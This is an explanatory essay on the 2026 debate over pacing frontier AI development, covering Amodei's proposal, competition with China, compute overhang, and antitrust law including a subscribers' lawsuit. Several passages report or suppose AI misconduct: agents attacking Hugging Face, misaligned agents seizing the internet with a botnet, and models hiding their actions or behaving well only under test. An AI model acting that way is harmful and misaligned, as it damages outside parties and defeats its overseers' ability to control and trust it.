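An industry can also raise the minimum safety standard for all its companies. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes in which companies set their own standards. The nuclear power scheme has a better reputation than the chemical manufacturing one, possibly because the nuclear regulator monitors the scheme and can impose penalties. A careful AI company might invent a safety practice and show that it works, but it would probably need a regulator to make reluctant competitors adopt it.

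Governments sometimes respond before any such scheme exists. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. The Trump administration then began to act as a gatekeeper for the industry, according to Axios. OpenAI later had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Anthropic's disclosure of the danger probably contributed more to this than its decision to withhold the model. A company can therefore influence the rules by telling officials what its models can do, without giving up its lead.

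Nolan describes the administration's approach as restriction with few rules and little transparency. Under that approach, the government had already used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Other developers could conclude that disclosing their models' capabilities would lead to similar restrictions. They would have more reason to follow Anthropic's example if every company had to disclose the same capabilities and knew in advance how the government would respond.

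## Is the case for slowing down sound?

In January, Dario Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". On 12 September, about six weeks after the employees asked governments in their letter to prepare for a slowdown, he wrote that it was time to begin one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains why he changed his mind.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei still thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or hacking. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can do all these things, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

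Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because models now help to build their successors. He fears that this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the damage was small, but argues that more capable agents, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Other companies, including his own, have had similar but milder incidents.

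He believes an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spend it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other uses for the time: better day-to-day operations, more research into how models work internally, and longer testing. He also wants the public to have time to debate how society should use AI.

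The essay's opening pages give no figure for the slowdown, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of its size. If a dangerous level of capability is two years away at the present speed, companies must slow to two-thirds of that speed to gain a year. If it is one year away, they must slow to half, and if it is six months away, to a third. In his warning about a botnet, Amodei puts one dangerous level 6 to 12 months away, so gaining a year would mean slowing to between a third and half of the present speed. He says progress would "still seem fast", which may be true, but the slowdown would be far larger than Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model.

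The plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives outside experts employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, partly because of competition law.
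3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of ambition for a deal with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

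No leading developer agreed to the pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Musk launched xAI in July. The letter probably had more effect on politics. In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

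The signatories had an answer to Amodei's question about the extra time. They wanted developers to write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, and policymakers to set up capable regulators. Neither task requires a model that can deceive anyone. More than three years later, the employees who signed the July 2026 letter said the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of AI. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is therefore a better argument against pausing in 2023 for alignment research than against pausing to build institutions, though six months might have been too short for that as well.

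Training would continue under his proposal, which, unlike the 2023 letter, has no fixed ceiling or end date. It begins with inspection, because companies can't trust each other's promises without it.

### The first replies

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He said the need for pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks. Both men say that pacing does not mean stopping, but Altman allows for temporary stops. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he says that OpenAI must be willing to pause, slow down or withhold a system until it can make a convincing safety case. He would therefore stop work on a model if its safety case failed, while the rest of the industry carried on.

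Musk posted only "Dario is right". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. The New Indian Express column is harsher, noting that none of the three named a rate of progress and that their endorsements required no sacrifice. The second point is a little unfair to Altman, since a company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy.

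Governments were less welcoming. Within days, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI development and protect an American monopoly.

### China

Trump's main objection is that the United States must not lose its lead, because "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that if China led, "nothing else would matter". Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far the democracies can slow down. He wants to protect that lead with controls on chip exports, better security against theft and a crackdown on *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger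 model's answers.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add about two months to that gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their strongest models internally for months before release, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

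China would be further behind if its developers could not learn from American ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American developers have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, cuts that lead by about half. Chinese developers also save money by buying training data months later, at a fraction of the price.

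These estimates suggest a limit on how long the United States could slow down by itself. If half of China's progress depends on America's, and America drops to half speed, the 6.5-month gap between them closes after 26 months, when America has given up 13 months of progress. On these assumptions, America could gain one extra year without China's agreement, but not two. Tighter chip controls would extend the limit, while theft of an American model or faster progress in China would shorten it.

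ChinaTalk also concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead in a slowdown, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability requires several times more computing power, so losing some of that power shortens the lead less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, giving up half of the computing power would shorten the lead by only about three months. Delaying releases while development continued would shorten it even less and might widen the true gap, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But that would not be pacing, and it would give American companies sole access to their strongest systems for longer.

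The American lead may be weakest in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new protections have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. A customer who uses a coding agent can still see the files it edits and the tests it runs, even if the developer hides the model's reasoning. Chinese developers can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. ChinaTalk thinks they have copied the most in programming and are closest to the Americans there.

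A preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute casts doubt on whether export controls are the right remedy. In one outcome of its model, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. According to The New Indian Express, this outcome ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Yet Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information with Beijing about incidents. Sharing more information would require little sacrifice, but it would work only if China's leaders believed it, and the Global Times's reaction suggests that at least some people in Beijing would suspect a trick.

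All this assumes that a Chinese lead would be a disaster. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI so powerful that none of those matter. A short Chinese lead in ordinary software would be tolerable. The objection to slowing down is much stronger if the leader's models improve themselves and the lead keeps growing, but then the danger of losing control also grows.

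### A stockpile of computing power

Factories would keep making chips during a slowdown. If companies then resumed at full speed, they could train much larger models at once and skip the intermediate stages at which researchers might have noticed a problem. Researchers call this unused capacity a *computing overhang*. Altman cited this overhang in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one reason reaching AGI early might be safer.

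The estimates for China allow a rough calculation of the jump. If 16 times as much computing power is worth 13 months of progress, four times as much is worth about six and a half. A company that stopped training for a year while its stock of chips quadrupled, then used all of them, would jump ahead by about six and a half months at once. That is a large jump, though the company would still be behind where it would have been without the stop. The jump would be bigger if researchers had also spent the year inventing better training methods that nobody had tried at scale.

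The objection applies more to a complete stop than to pacing. A company that works at half speed still builds every intermediate model and has twice as long to study each one. It can use the spare chips to run safety tests or serve customers. A long slowdown would probably also reduce orders for chips, although Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing contracts.

An agreement that collapsed would be more dangerous, because each company would have a stockpile and would expect its rivals to use theirs immediately. Companies that agree to slow down should therefore also agree on how quickly they may speed up again.

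### Delayed cures

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a slowdown will delay cures, and people will die who could have been saved.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, and a slowdown postpones this by one year. The delay would then result in 30 million additional deaths. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity would kill about 8.2 billion people, so the delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% may easily believe that a year of safety work would achieve this, but someone who puts it at 0.1% must reject the delay, because even removing the danger completely would not save enough lives.

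The calculation counts only people alive now. Including future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent them from ever living. For a patient with a 20% chance of dying this year from a disease that AI could cure, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 20 percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a much smaller reduction would be enough. No measurement can determine how governments should weigh the patient's claim against everyone else's.

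Pacing might delay cures by less than it delays new models. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and new drugs would still have to pass clinical trials, which take years. Pacing could also slow economic growth, but it would give workers more time to adapt, and Amodei lists serious economic disruption among AI's risks.

### Would developers use the time well?

An extra year does little good if companies spend it on the wrong work. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that well-run companies and moderate caution are enough to make AI safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, does not think that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has admitted that no plan for aligning superintelligent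 models exists yet, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni*.

An extra year could still be useful despite these objections. Researchers could discover why a training method produces dangerous behaviour, or learn to detect it earlier, without solving alignment as a whole. But the objections do count against the stronger claim in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small". A slowdown that gains a year or two might be worthwhile and still leave a risk that most people would refuse to accept.

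A developer with tens of billions of dollars in annual computing bills will also be tempted to use a slowdown to improve its products instead of working on safety. The two kinds of work overlap, because customers pay more for a model that follows instructions reliably. A company could honestly describe work on reliability as alignment and end the slowdown with a much more capable model. Embedded evaluators could see how many chips and researchers a company had moved to safety work, and whether it had dropped a planned improvement to make room for that work.

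### Is the danger overstated?

Few sceptics go as far as Trump, who used the word "hoax". The investor David Sacks argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission, and that companies already have a reason to avoid misaligned AI because they are liable for the harm it does. Zuckerberg and Huang made similar arguments in September.

The New Indian Express replies that OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, not customers, and that nobody can insure against a global catastrophe. Sacks is right that the leading companies are free to slow down, but that doesn't address Amodei's worry about the companies that choose not to.

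The weakest step in Amodei's argument is the inference from the Hugging Face incident to a takeover of the internet. He imagines more capable agents that are just as misaligned. But models might become easier to align as they understand people's intentions better, and companies have strengthened their safeguards since the summer. Models might also become better at hiding what they do. The incident shows that agents can cause harm nobody asked for, but not which of these tendencies will be stronger.

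Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months can at least be checked. If the strongest models still cannot build and keep such a botnet in isolated tests by September 2027, he will have been wrong about how soon the danger would arrive. The absence of an attack would prove less, since better safeguards could also explain it.

Hubinger considers current models low-risk but puts the chance that AI will kill people within ten years above 10%, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express points out that a large enough imagined disaster can justify any pause, and that the people who want the pause are the ones estimating the disaster's size. This is a fair objection to arguing from the size of the disaster alone, but it is weaker when people state a probability and how much a delay would reduce it, because others can then dispute both numbers.

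Some critics suspect that Amodei has commercial reasons to emphasise the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. This timing is a reason to ask whether a joint slowdown would protect the leading companies from competition, but Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse.

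### Slowing down or stopping

Other critics accept the danger and think Amodei proposes far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei would slow to about 50, but Häggström wants the driver to stop.

After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait before using new models for AI research, Häggström wrote that he should have said 85. If six more generations of Claude separated today's models from an extremely dangerous one, the waits would total 84 days, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, so it would be wrong to treat 84 days as its whole plan.

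The comparison with fog leaves out the possibility that developers learn about the danger as they go. Amodei believes that each generation of models teaches researchers more about where the danger lies and how to avoid it. If that is true, going slowly has an advantage over stopping. But if researchers can't tell a safe model from one that only behaves well in tests, going slowly delays the danger without helping them see it.

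Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries would then negotiate a long slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. He expects safe superintelligence to need many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead allows.

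Amodei calls a stop "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he lost that belief.

Without a deal, both men would try to stay ahead of China. Lifland would use much of the American lead early to make an agreement more likely, while Amodei would use it gradually for safety research. Amodei's approach is better if alignment needs only a year or two and China is unlikely to sign anything. If alignment needs ten years, the democracies cannot gain enough time through gradual pacing, and Lifland is right to put diplomacy first even if it is unlikely to succeed.

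### Evidence and values

Researchers can test parts of this disagreement. They can measure the gap with China and see whether it changes when American companies delay their models. They can also check whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next, which would show whether extra time produces lasting knowledge. How long alignment will take is also a factual question, but the answer may remain unknown until the work is nearly finished.

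Two people who agreed on all of this could still disagree about how fast to develop AI. One might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for earlier cures, while the other might think no company has the right to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it. They might also disagree about whether a Chinese-led order would be nearly as bad as losing control to AI. Trump speaks as if a Chinese victory were the worst possible outcome. Someone who thinks an AI takeover would be far worse should be willing to give up some of the American lead to prevent it.

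People outside the United States and China may reject both positions. The New Indian Express notes that every tool Amodei proposes for slowing China would also slow a country in third place, such as India. Kumari warns that if the United States and China treat AI mainly as a race, other countries will have less influence over the rules for AI but will still share the consequences.

Karpf objects mainly to who makes the decision. He thinks people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and wants governments to require every frontier company to admit evaluators. But he argues that legislation takes time and AI is moving very quickly, so companies should begin setting standards together while lawmakers work. In the meantime, the heads of the competing companies would choose the pace.

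## Would a joint slowdown entrench the leaders, and is it lawful?

When the heads of competing companies agree on a pace of development, they also agree on how hard to compete. Smaller developers fear *entrenchment*, in which the market leaders' advantage becomes fixed. That would be a much milder form of concentrated power than a coup, but it could leave the public dependent on three or four companies for a long time. American competition law subjects agreements between rivals to close scrutiny for much the same reason.

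### What smaller developers fear

In an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today "is going to dominate the market share", David Bellamy told the American broadcaster NPR. He is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which makes open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates, and he estimates that its model is about six months behind the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The same NPR report, WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, quotes Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who thinks a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would favour the few laboratories that already have the most computing power, capital and ways of reaching customers.

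Aidan Gomez, another Cohere founder, is more concerned about who writes the rules. He doesn't want them to come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", The Indian Express reports in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

All three men work for competitors of the leading companies, so they have an interest in objecting. Alvaro Bedoya, who doesn't speak for a competitor, served under President Biden as a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. He told NPR that when powerful companies take control of a market, smaller rivals can only sell themselves to one of those companies or go out of business.

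David Sacks has accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules for their industry to suit themselves. According to Fortune (2026), he said in August 2026 that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Sacks was attacking Amodei's proposals for regulation, whereas Frosst and Bellamy object to a slowdown. Regulation and a slowdown can harm small companies in different ways.

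Regulation harms small developers through fixed costs. Testing a model, securing it and paying lawyers to document the work cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. If the bill were $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.06% of its October run rate on it, but a company with $200 million in revenue would spend a quarter of that revenue and might well stop training frontier models.

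A freeze would harm companies behind the leaders even if complying cost them nothing, because building a better model is their best chance of winning customers. Without new models, companies would have to compete on price, marketing and the capacity to serve many users at once, and the leaders are stronger at all three.

### It depends on who slows down

Take a developer that is six months behind the leader and normally advances at the same speed. Its prospects vary a great deal with the terms of the slowdown:

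| Terms | What happens to the follower |
|---|---|
| Everyone stops | It stays six months behind until the freeze ends |
| Everyone works at half speed | It needs 12 months instead of six to match today's best model, and the leader has moved on by then |
| Only the leader works at half speed | It catches up after 12 months |
| Nobody may pass a level three months beyond today's best model | The leader gets there after three months and the follower after nine, and they are then equal |

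So Bellamy is right about a freeze that applies to everyone, but a slowdown that applied only to the leaders would help his institute. It would help less if the institute learns a lot from the leaders' models, since the institute's own progress would then slow too.

Limits on computing power work similarly. If the leader has 16 units and the follower has two, halving everyone's computing power leaves the leader with eight times as much as the follower, as before. Capping each company at four units would reduce the leader's advantage to two to one without affecting the follower. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei has suggested that coordination could cover the amount of computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. He wants coordination among frontier companies, so a company like Cohere would probably not have to slow down until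 it was much closer to the frontier.

Leading companies have the most reason to refuse the terms that best protect competition. If only the leaders slow down, they lose their lead, possibly to a company with weaker safeguards. A common ceiling partly solves this, because followers can catch up but must meet the same safety requirements as everyone else before going further. But the ceiling could reduce the leaders' profits, because customers have little reason to pay extra once several companies offer equally capable models. A small company would also face the fixed costs of meeting the requirements just as it becomes a serious competitor.

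### Exemptions for smaller developers

The usual response to concerns about fixed costs is to exempt smaller developers or weaker models, as Amodei's and Hassabis's testing plans both would. In August Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". He also said it was an oversimplification to treat all regulation as regulatory capture, or all of it as a check on corporate power. Fortune reports that he thought the effect depended on what the regulation contained.

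That is a reasonable reply to Sacks, but it doesn't settle how to measure size. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects small businesses, but a company that earns little can still train a dangerous model if a government or a rich investor pays for the chips. An alternative would be to test every frontier model and charge developers in proportion to their revenue. A fee of 0.1% would be $81 million for Anthropic and $200,000 for the company with $200 million in revenue.

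Exemptions also don't reduce the leaders' influence over the tests. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold has some say in whether a competitor's model passes it. It gives Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding security flaws in critical infrastructure, as an example of exclusive cooperation. Members get access to Claude Mythos Preview that other companies don't have. Restricting a model that can break into computers makes sense for safety, but it also gives the members a commercial advantage.

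### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law since 1890, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts have read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. They use two methods to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Courts usually apply the *rule of reason*, weighing how an agreement helps competition against how it harms it. A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, meaning judges condemn them without considering their effects or motives. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If several developers agreed to train fewer models, a court could easily regard that as a limit on output.

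The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was harmful. It added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

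Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought anything from them. This difference is real, but it is one of degree, since a badly designed bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer. Developers could also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football. The Court refused to condemn the colleges' restrictions automatically, because teams must agree on some rules to have any football to sell. But the colleges still lost, and AI companies would find it hard to argue that they cannot sell AI without agreeing to slow down.

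### Why an effective pause is legally riskier

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, have proposed a scheme that Felstead uses to show how the legal risk varies. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. Work resumes once researchers have dealt with the danger and the model meets a safety threshold.

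If each company decides for itself whether to stop, it faces little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. If the companies sign a contract to stop together, a court could treat it as automatically illegal. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells them all when to stop. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt its competitors' work.

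His main point is that the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove there was an agreement. This is a particular problem in a stag hunt, where each company would gladly wait if it were sure the others would, because the evidence that reassures a competitor could later help a plaintiff.

OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival has a similar problem. Merely promising to stop would arguably have been OpenAI's own decision, but it also promised to assist the rival, presumably with the rival's consent. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests this could turn the promise into an unlawful agreement once OpenAI acted on it.

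### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for Northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all individual Americans who bought a subscription to any of them on or after 12 September, according to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

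The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes a subscription worth less. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance, and argue that the companies also confirmed the agreement in public. They rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They also point to contacts going back to July, when employees of several companies signed the letter about pacing.

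The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, thinks AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety, CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want an injunction against joint limits on development speed, computing power, training and release dates. They also want treble damages, or three times the loss they can prove.

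The evidence for the alleged agreement looks weak so far, since Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei without naming a rate of progress. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behavior by rivals isn't enough. A promise to admit outside evaluators also doesn't limit anyone's output. The plaintiffs' best evidence is probably the private talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that these had been going on for several weeks. The case would be much stronger if the companies discussed training schedules in those talks.

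The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after they sued, so they would need to prove that better models would have come sooner without the agreement. Critics such as Legum doubted in September that Anthropic was holding back at all. If the critics were right, subscribers lost nothing, so the plaintiffs would have to prove that Anthropic did hold back.

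Even a defeat might not cost the companies much money. Suppose 30 million subscribers pay $20 a month and the slowdown reduces the value of each subscription by 5%. The subscribers would lose $360 million a year, and trebling would bring the damages to about $1.1 billion. Four companies of this size could pay that. The injunction would matter more, because it would prohibit the kind of coordination Amodei thinks is necessary.

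SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoked an arbitration clause. In late October the plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge denied the company's bid to separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November. That ruling was procedural and leaves open whether there was an agreement and whether it broke the law.

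### Testing together and slowing together

Competition lawyers are much less worried about joint safety work than about a joint slowdown. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers it lawful for rivals to test models together or share information about threats, because courts would apply the rule of reason. But it regards that rule as a fragile basis for an agreement to slow innovation, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). Holland & Knight similarly thinks a court would view companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables very differently from companies that agree to slow down.

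Antitrust officials have a precedent for treating some cooperation as lawful. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department, which both enforce federal antitrust law, announced that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, alluded to that statement in September 2026 and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". His predecessor Jonathan Kanter also thinks legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption. But the 2014 statement covers information such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. As Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes, it does not settle whether competitors may coordinate their pace or release dates.

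Companies may be too nervous to cooperate even when the law allows it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter even demonstrably beneficial collaboration. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but mainly ones they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for legal reasons, though commercial secrecy could explain this just as well.

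### Does pacing need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies or "at least" enabled them. The government could enable the talks without taking part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not believe it needed to wait "for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The next day, Lehane said the three companies needed no waiver to coordinate on safety, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports.

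The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew coordination might be illegal, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

Amodei and Altman may have had different activities in mind. Altman was writing about giving people confidence that AI is safe, which evaluators and shared test results can do without any limit on output. Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of progress. On the lawyers' view, both are right, because companies can start using evaluators and sharing test results without a waiver but need the government's help to limit the rate of progress.

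The government has shown little interest in giving it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, a combination he called "moat-digging", though he stressed that he was speaking for himself. By October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for what *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes as a "broad exemption", which sounds much broader than Amodei's narrow waiver. Ferguson's suspicion is sensible when the applicants would also write the rules, but it is less persuasive against a short exemption that has published terms and is open to any developer.

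The accord that Trump signed with several of the same companies in September gives them no immunity either, as Legal 500 points out.

### Lawful ways to slow down

A company can always decide to slow down alone. It can publish its reasons and test results, and others can draw their own conclusions. It should be more careful about promises that depend on what competitors do. In June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on AI's effects on society, wrote that it expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It is useful for safety that competitors know this condition, but a plaintiff could call the statement an offer to coordinate.

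Companies can also work through a standards body that sets technical requirements for safety. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, has asked the competition agencies to confirm that they will look favourably on safety standards if participation stays "open and nondiscriminatory". Open participation would also help limit entrenchment, because Cohere could help write the standard. Hassabis's proposed body could use this route for its tests. If it also coordinated a slowdown, as he suggests it might, its members would again be agreeing on output.

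Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review*, a letter stating whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The agencies could also publish general guidance. They withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in early 2026 they asked for views on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, requested guidance on AI safety. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wants the agencies to apply the rule of reason routinely to joint safety testing. ICLE also proposed protecting research collaborations between companies with a combined market share of up to 25%, but the four defendants would almost certainly exceed that limit.

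These forms of clearance bind only the agency that grants them. Judges may find official guidance persuasive, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. If Amodei wants a waiver that reliably protects the companies from a case like *Buist*, Congress would have to enact it.

Congress has limited antitrust liability for some cooperation before. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and participants can avoid treble damages. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead proposes a narrow amendment to protect restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, with a time limit and outside review. A 2015 law exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law altogether.

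Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed something similar for AI. Their proposal would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models. Bloomberg reported in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The proposal would make it safer for companies to warn one another, but as described it would not let them agree on a pace of development.

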